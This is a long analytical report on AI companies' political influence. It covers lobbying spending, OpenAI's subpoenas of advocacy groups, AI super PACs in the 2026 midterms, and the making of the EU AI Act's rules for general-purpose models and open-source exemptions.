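Legislators may still take the association's position as the view of the whole industry. One expert in the 2024 interviews called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. Others thought an association's largest members have the most say over its positions. If so, a few companies can make their own view look like an industry consensus.

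### Experts, trips and advertisements

Companies pay for a good deal of AI research, and legislators rely on researchers for advice, so companies can influence that advice without anyone lying. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view".

Readers can allow for company ties only if they know about them. In 2024, seventeen researchers published an article arguing that AI risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit to drastic measures. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others, including Fei-Fei Li, had co-founded AI or data companies. A note added later said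 that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

That was a serious lapse, but it doesn't show that the companies shaped the argument. Li later helped lead Newsom's expert report, which undercut the case for waiting until AI had caused harm, so her business interests would have been a poor way to predict her conclusions.

Trips give companies more time with congressional staff than office meetings do. In late May 2026, the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of the trade association ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas. The aides spent three days there on tours and at dinners and briefings, where they met executives of companies such as Dell, Google and Nvidia. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the guests included lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative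 directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two leading House Democrats on AI. House rules generally let groups that employ lobbyists pay only for one-day trips, but a separate nonprofit that employs none can pay for longer ones.

Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, with its three-year freeze on some state laws, four days after the aides returned from their trip. ITI praised the draft. The trip is unlikely to have produced the freeze, because the draft is 269 pages long and would have taken more than four days to write. The trip might have made the aides more sympathetic to the draft, but even that is doubtful in Lieu's case, because he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July.

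Companies use advertising to influence voters and, through them, legislators. According to Wei and colleagues, the trade association TechNet spent $25 million on a campaign about AI's benefits. Andreessen Horowitz took a more direct approach, setting up a website, stopsb1047.com, where it warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

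### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode was sponsoring the bill. Calvin made the subpoena public in October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. By his account, OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about the bill. The company also subpoenaed other nonprofits, such as the Midas Project, that had criticized its plan to restructure.

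OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who had sued to stop the restructuring. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. He called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

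Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk, since a party to a lawsuit may ask who is paying for the other side's supporters. It is a much weaker explanation of why OpenAI needed documents about a state safety bill. There is no proof that the company meant to intimidate anyone, but a small nonprofit has to find a lawyer whatever the motive. If OpenAI did mean to intimidate Encode, it failed. Encode kept campaigning and later criticized Anthropic's draft too.

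### What do companies spend?

Meta spends far more on federal lobbying than the companies that specialize in AI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry. The figures for the first half of 2026 come mainly from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. The third-quarter figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

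| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | About $13 million | $5.9 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.4 million in the first quarter | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million | – |
| Microsoft | – | About $5 million | – |
| Anthropic | Less than in the first half of 2026 | $3.5 million | Part of the combined figure below |
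| OpenAI | – | $2.2 million | Part of the combined figure below |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia combined | – | – | About $7.5 million |

The combined lobbying spending of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia was 61 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Judging by the second-quarter figures, nearly half of that spending probably comes from Nvidia, a chipmaker that cares a great deal about export controls. Anthropic also lobbies on export controls and cybersecurity, alongside safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the first quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying than in any previous quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

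AI is still a small part of the lobbying business. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That is under 5 percent of the $2.8 billion in fees that all lobbying firms reported, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Adding lobbying firms' earnings to companies' own lobbying totals would count some money twice, because a company's total is supposed to include what it pays outside firms.

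In California, Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on lobbying related to generative AI and technology funding, according to Route Fifty (2026). In 2024, it spent $10 million fighting AI rules and a bill to fund journalism. CalMatters' *big tech spends big in california* (2026) puts the technology industry's spending on state politics at $39 million in 2025, but this includes campaigns and donations as well as lobbying. Meta alone moved $20 million to its own political committee that year.

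A comparable total for the groups that want safety laws is hard to find. TechEquity, a California nonprofit that favors AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, about a seventeenth of Google's figure. At the federal level, industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023, according to a count by the watchdog Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues. Safety groups, universities, unions and everyone else hired the other 15 percent. Both the safety groups and the industry's spending have grown since then.

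The industry has much more money than its critics, but Anthropic spends some of its share arguing for mandatory tests, and both sides have election money through super PACs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was wrong when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### What disclosure leaves out

A federal lobbying report lists the bills and subjects a company lobbied on and the total it spent. The company doesn't have to disclose which side it took, how it divided the money among bills, or which members its lobbyists met. Two companies that each spent $1 million, one supporting the FRONTIER Act and the other trying to defeat it, could file nearly identical reports. Companies can also choose between different legal definitions of lobbying, so their totals aren't strictly comparable.

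Executives usually don't have to register as lobbyists, because the requirement exempts anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for the company. A chief executive's phone call to the president may matter more than a year of meetings with aides, but it won't appear in the company's lobbying report. The reported spending totals also generally leave out research grants and advertising. Staff trips have to be disclosed, but in separate filings.

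### What has research found?

Wei and colleagues interviewed their experts in January and February 2024. They recruited people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence through academia in 10.

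The experts worried mostly about weak rules or no rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. These interviews are useful because much lobbying leaves no public trace, but they record only what informed people believed. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before almost all the fights over state bills.

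*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines whether senators had absorbed the industry's ideas. Leach analyzed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and grouped the statements by theme. Industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

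Both senators and witnesses expressed these beliefs at the hearings, but the hearings don't show who got them from whom. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, although there were 21 witnesses, and classifies Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry. Senators who shared the beliefs could still want strict rules. Blumenthal, who thought a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen, later sponsored a bill requiring federal tests before release.

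The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested a more specific theory, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. It collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Removing very short comments and mass mailings reduced the total from 13,698 to 2,664. The study then used a language model to extract the sources each remaining comment cited.

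Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, advocacy groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Trade associations cited more than three times as much law as businesses did, which suggests that companies leave some of the legal argument to them. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone give companies an information advantage.

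This is good evidence about what people sent to agencies, but the study didn't measure whether any of it changed a rule. A company's unsupported sentence about its own costs might persuade an official more than 20 footnotes from a university. The comments also went to federal agencies, while legislators and governors decided whether the state bills became law. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they didn't change the binding text.

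*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses news reports to identify 27 patterns of corporate influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The catalog is helpful for seeing what companies try, but it can't show how often they succeed, because failed lobbying is less likely to make the news.

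### Stopping a bill, weakening it, or keeping it from being written

Whether lobbying works depends partly on what a company wants. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as its opponents wanted, though his earlier warnings about overregulation suggest he might have done so anyway. In Illinois, trade associations failed to stop SB 315.

The evidence that lobbying weakens bills is better, because researchers can compare what a company asked for with what changed. The August 2024 amendments to California's SB 1047 match several requests in Anthropic's letter, and New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after complaints about the cost. But the sponsors in both states also needed the governor's signature, and a governor may dislike a clause for the same reasons a company does.

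Keeping a subject off the agenda is the hardest form of influence to detect, because there may be no bill to study. Companies can warn that any rule would help China, or steer discussion toward technical details they understand better than legislators do. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that many officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Some of those officials may therefore have decided not to write a bill. Members have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, so if companies hoped to keep Congress from discussing AI at all, they have failed.

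### Why spending figures can't settle the question

Google spent $10 million on lobbying in California in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and about a third as much in 2025, when he signed SB 53. This pattern is weak evidence that lobbying works, because SB 53 required much less of Google and gave the company less reason to fight it. The weaker requirements could explain both the lower spending and the signature. Some of the 2024 money also went toward fighting the journalism bill.

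Anthropic and OpenAI spent record amounts on federal lobbying in 2026, yet by December the bills in Congress were stricter than ever. This doesn't show that lobbying produces strict bills or that it fails. Companies spend more when they feel threatened, so even effective lobbying can look useless.

Dated documents would be more convincing evidence. If a company sent a legislator an unusual phrase that nobody else had asked for, and it appeared in the next version of the bill, that would show where the wording came from. The legislator's emails or later testimony might show why it was added. Public logs of legislators' meetings would help researchers find such cases, though one expert in the 2024 interviews expected the logs to do little to limit influence.

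Researchers could also look for changes in lobbying that are unrelated to the bill. For example, if a lobbyist who used to work for a committee member retires, a study could check whether that member's votes and amendments start to differ from those of similar colleagues. One case would prove little, and only three states have passed frontier AI laws, so a study covering hundreds of state AI bills would have a better chance of separating the effect of lobbying from other influences on votes.

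## What did AI election spending achieve in 2026?

Unlike lobbyists, who work on politicians already in office, super PACs try to influence who gets elected. Their spending is also easier to track than lobbyists' spending, because super PACs must report which candidates they spend money to support or oppose. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, the technology writer Molly White (2026) counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. That figure covers both primaries and the general election, and it includes groups that want strict AI laws and groups that oppose them.

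### A strategy copied from crypto

AI investors modeled their strategy on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raised a huge fund before the 2024 elections, spent heavily against candidates who favored regulation, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Its best-known target was Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the banking committee. Crypto groups spent about $40 million on that race, and Brown lost. Fairshake boasted that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

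An attack like this is aimed mainly at other politicians. No super PAC can spend $40 million against every member of Congress who opposes its agenda, but it doesn't have to if the rest see what happened to Brown and avoid the subject. Voters don't need to care about the subject either, because the ads can be about something else. According to Fortune (2024), the crypto industry's ads in the most important races of 2024 didn't mention crypto.

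The next year, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. That may be right, but voters had also just elected a president who had promised to help the crypto industry.

### Leading the Future and Public First

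Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and one national standard, started in August 2025. It spends through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Its biggest donors were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Other donors included the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, an investor whom supporters of SB 1047 had suspected of influencing Newsom.

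The group told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but a news report that Encode AI reposted in June gave a figure of just over $75 million. The higher number probably includes pledges that donors had not yet paid.

Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. The network consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. According to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), its aims include more openness from AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard.

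Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The gifts could still increase election spending, because if they pay for education that the nonprofit would have done anyway, it can spend the same amount from other donors on elections.

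Public First Action had other money. At the end of June, it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million directly to one of the super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

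Neither network is fully open about its money. Public First Action doesn't name its donors, so outsiders can't check how it has kept Anthropic's gifts separate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

The two sides are closer on policy than their fight suggests. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson of Public First said that preempting state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. They disagree most about how much Congress should have to do before it preempts state laws.

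### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first major target. Bores, a state assemblyman, was a lead sponsor of the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. CNBC reports that the network opposed him largely because he had pushed for a tougher law than the one Governor Hochul agreed to sign.

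By February 19, the network had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Some of the attack ads concerned his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. These ads were a good way to hurt him among Manhattan Democrats, but an odd choice for a group that had taken money from a Palantir founder.

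Leading the Future had used similar tactics in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI and crypto groups there mostly ran ads promising to fight President Trump and defend liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to their own industries.

Published totals for the Bores race differ because they count different things:

- Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores.
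- Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Sataua's count. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives $19 million, which covers all the super PACs that favor AI safety rules.
- Sledge's figure of $21.3 million combines what the two networks spent for and against him. It is slightly lower than the sum of Sataua's figures, perhaps because of different filing dates.
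- Outside groups of every kind, including those with no interest in AI, spent more than $40 million on the race.

On June 23, Bores finished second in a field of five, a few thousand votes behind another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent. Lasher had been the favorite, with $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

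Both sides had reason to be disappointed. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation. Leading the Future defeated the candidate Public First wanted, but the seat went to someone with much the same views on AI.

Nathan Calvin of Encode saw the result as a partial success. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly won him a seat in Congress. The attacks did make Bores famous, but little-known candidates often start in single digits. Calvin's account also leaves out the $15 million or more that other groups spent to help Bores, about twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

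The margin was only a few thousand votes, so the attack ads may still have decided the race. If they did, Leading the Future was surprisingly reluctant to take credit. Vlasto didn't celebrate the result in a statement afterward, and someone familiar with the group's plans said it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else. In 2024, by contrast, Fairshake boasted about Brown's defeat so that other politicians would expect the same treatment.

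### What happened in November?

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, 42 percent of it on Bores's race. They were much more cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

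Leading the Future's donors were also losing interest. The group reported no new donations in the third quarter. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from employees. Conway regretted having given anything, according to an aide. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) describes industry donors as holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped.

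In South Carolina, Leading the Future and an allied super PAC that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the total at $4.1 million, which may leave out some of the allied group's spending.

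The table combines White's and Sataua's results for nine of the races where AI groups spent money. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC of technology workers and activists who want stronger rules.

| Race | AI money | Spender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and its ally | Annie Andrews (D) won |
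| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (D) won |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Leading the Future; Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) won |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Leading the Future; Public First | Moskowitz won |
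| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Public First | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | Ricketts beat an independent |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |
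| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (D) won |

Every Democrat in the table won, whichever AI group had supported or opposed them. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans it supported in Florida and Alabama lost too, even though it spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future in Florida. These results look like a good year for Democrats, and they are poor evidence of what voters thought of either network.

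Some of the headlines also gave the AI industry too large a share of the losses. *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) reported that $74.7 million of crypto and AI money in the general election went to the losing side. About $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate. The AI spending White lists for the nine competitive races the two industries lost totals only about $7 million.

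The AI industry's opponents probably spent more than the industry did. Shortly before the election, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put direct spending by groups that promote AI at about $29 million. Even allowing for some late spending, that is well under half of White's $79 million, and most of the rest came from groups that want stronger rules.

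### Why a high win rate means little

By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting, according to CNBC. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races. These records are weak evidence that the spending changed results, because AI groups usually support incumbents, who usually win.

White separates the races that money might have affected from the ones it almost certainly didn't. She counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rates it a toss-up or as leaning toward one party, and she uses polls to classify primaries. Of the 171 contests in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money, 105 (61 percent) were safe, but these received only 18 percent of the money. The 44 competitive contests received 72 percent.

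Fairshake's results show how much difference this makes. It said that it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, a success rate of 92 percent. By White's slightly different count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, and ten of the 18 that were competitive:

- All races: (74 + 10) ÷ 92 = 91 percent
- Competitive races only: 10 ÷ 18 = 56 percent
- All races, if it had lost every competitive one: 74 ÷ 92 = 80 percent

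A group can therefore claim to win four out of five races without affecting any of them. Fairshake did much worse measured by money than by races, since about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Small payments to sure winners can still be useful to the donor, even if they don't change the election result. The winner may be grateful, and will be in Congress when the next AI bill comes up.

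The win rate in competitive races is a better measure, but it doesn't show the effect of the spending either. A group that picks candidates who are slightly ahead will do well even if its ads have no effect, while one that tries to rescue allies in trouble will do badly even if its ads help. Graham's defeat shows that $4.8 million wasn't enough to save her and that her opponent could use the money's source against her. It doesn't prove that the money backfired, since Leading the Future spent so much on her partly because she was in danger.

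### Did the money change what politicians do?

Kovacevich described the spending as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushed AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First's promise to help those politicians weakens that threat. A legislator who looked at Bores's campaign would have seen $8 million in attacks, but also about twice that much in support. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. Crypto's opponents in 2024 had no comparable fund to defend them.

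Few politicians have acted as if they feared Leading the Future. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. Several members of Congress have since put their names to bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Leading the Future also gave $200,000 to support the reelection of Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which makes it harder for the group to discourage similar bills.

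Some legislators may still have decided not to sponsor a bill because they didn't want to be targeted as Bores was, and they would have had no reason to say so. But the policies that Leading the Future wanted have become less likely. Sam Altman, whose company's president had helped to pay for the network, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then he had his own reasons to distance OpenAI from the spending, but he was right that it wasn't achieving the network's main aim.

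Public First can't claim much more credit for the change in Congress, because the Mythos announcement and the break-in at Hugging Face would have alarmed legislators even without campaign ads.

### Did it make voters care more about AI?

Polls from 2026 show that Americans were worried about AI. Rogelberg reports that 57 percent of voters told NBC News in March that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Rouhandeh cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent had fears or concerns about AI's growth. These questions measured worry, not preferences between particular laws. Hashim and Irwin are probably right that most voters want AI regulation, but a voter who wants it may have no view on licensing or preemption.

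Most voters also cared more about other issues than about AI. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other, but only to 29th place. This helps explain why the ads usually weren't about AI.

Data centers were different, because people can see them and worry about their own water and electricity bills. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to them influenced several important races. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. This anger hurt candidates like Graham, but people who vote against data centers do not necessarily want safety tests on frontier models.

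In an interview with The Intercept, Bores argued that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue. It clearly did among politicians, journalists and donors. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of his defeat, and its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. The effect on ordinary voters is much less certain. They learn nothing about AI from an ad about ICE or Trump, so they would have had to learn about the fight from news coverage of who was paying for the ads.

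## Did Europe's AI Act divide people in the same way?

The European Union adopted binding rules for general-purpose AI models in 2024, a few months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. People argued about them in much the same terms as in California. But the most important opponents were national governments with domestic AI companies to protect, and none of them could stop the law alone.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where the 27 national governments sit, must then agree on one text.

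### How models got into the law

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated uses of AI, the approach that opponents of SB 1047 later recommended to California. A company selling AI for a "high-risk" purpose, such as hiring, would have had to meet detailed requirements, but the draft had no separate rules for the underlying model. That left a gap, because a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't see how the developer trained or tested the model. The Council brought general-purpose AI into its version in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", an older name for much the same thing.

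OpenAI had started lobbying before then. In a 2022 paper that Time magazine later published, the company told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Parliament's text did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for this. In May 2023, about a week after asking US senators for a licensing agency, Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

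### Why France, Germany and Italy resisted

By the fall of 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on stricter duties for more powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy rejected the plan. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from the three countries' AI companies.

The three governments proposed their alternative in an unofficial paper. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Developers would have had to publish "model cards", short descriptions of their models. TechInformed quotes the governments' main argument, that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Andrew Ng made almost the same argument against SB 1047 the following year.

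The two companies at the center of this were Mistral, a Paris startup less than a year old, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. Aleph Alpha had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers that included German companies such as Bosch and SAP. The French and German governments hoped that a successful company at home would make them less dependent on American AI. That hope explains Italy's position less well, because Italy had no AI company as prominent.

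Investors in California had to persuade politicians that a bill would hurt startups, but European ministers made that argument themselves. American investors were involved in Europe too. Andreessen Horowitz led a €385 million investment in Mistral, which the company announced within days of the final deal on the Act. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its best model without publishing the weights. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because they had heard so much about Mistral as an independent European company that believed in openness. The timing is awkward for Mistral, though it doesn't show that Microsoft was behind the earlier lobbying.

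The governments also faced criticism at home. On November 28, a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure".

### The compromise

Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments that represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them, but they needed a fourth government to block the Act. On their own, they could only delay it and bargain over it. Newsom could veto a bill on his own, even though both chambers had passed it by wide margins.

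The Commission proposed a weaker text that kept the two tiers, and negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes the main terms as they emerged. All developers of general-purpose models would have basic duties. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations would automatically count as posing "systemic risk", and its developer would have further duties. The AI Office, a new part of the Commission, could add other models to this category based on criteria such as how many businesses use them.

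France still thought the threshold was too low and the copyright disclosures too broad. It conceded both points, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*, and the national ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Two committees of Parliament then backed it by 71 votes to 8.

Others thought the threshold was too high. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) pointed out that it covered only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models. He wanted 10^24, which would have included GPT-3.5 and the Claude and Bard of the time. France turned out to have reason to worry for Mistral. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) noted that by February 2025, Epoch AI listed Mistral Large 2 among the models above the threshold.

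### What the open-source exemption lifts

Parliament's 2023 text exempted open-source AI, but Open Future pointed out in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* that the exemption did not cover foundation models. Stability AI, which released an open image generator, complained in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that the text treated a small improvement to an old model the same as a powerful new one.

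Nonprofits and open-source platforms wanted more than tiered duties. In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, GitHub and their allies also asked for a clear statement that publishing AI components in a public repository does not by itself bring a developer under the Act. They pointed out that large technology companies owned only two of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, while individuals owned nine and universities and startups together owned the other nine.

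The final exemption is narrower than its reputation. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 53* and the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
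| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft and attack | Never applied | Applies |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Making money from the model ends the exemption. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, this includes charging for technical support, but not simply putting the model on an open repository. A company that gives away its weights but earns its income from support contracts therefore has to do the paperwork.

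The European Commission's *Recital 104*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, gives the reasoning. Publishing a model already reveals much of what the documentation would contain, so the law can waive the documentation. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on both remain. Openness also doesn't make a dangerous model less dangerous, so the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112*, officials should hear about such models early because protective measures may be harder to carry out once a developer has released the weights.

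Critics disagreed about whether the exemption was too narrow or too wide. Castro (2024), in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, objected that it applied only under limited conditions and that the Act would still heavily burden open-source AI. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) called the result a mix of the Council's and Parliament's positions. The group thought the exemption went too far in excusing open developers from transparency duties. It feared that the lack of an agreed definition of open-source AI would lead to "open washing", in which companies call a model open to avoid rules. Creative Commons' *EU AI Act final version appears to include promising changes* (2023) was more positive about the exemption, but doubted that compute measures a model's actual impact.

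Developers who modify other people's models did better. The Commission treats them as responsible for a model only if they use more than a third of its original training compute, and even then they have to document only their own changes. But the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's top court could read the Act differently.

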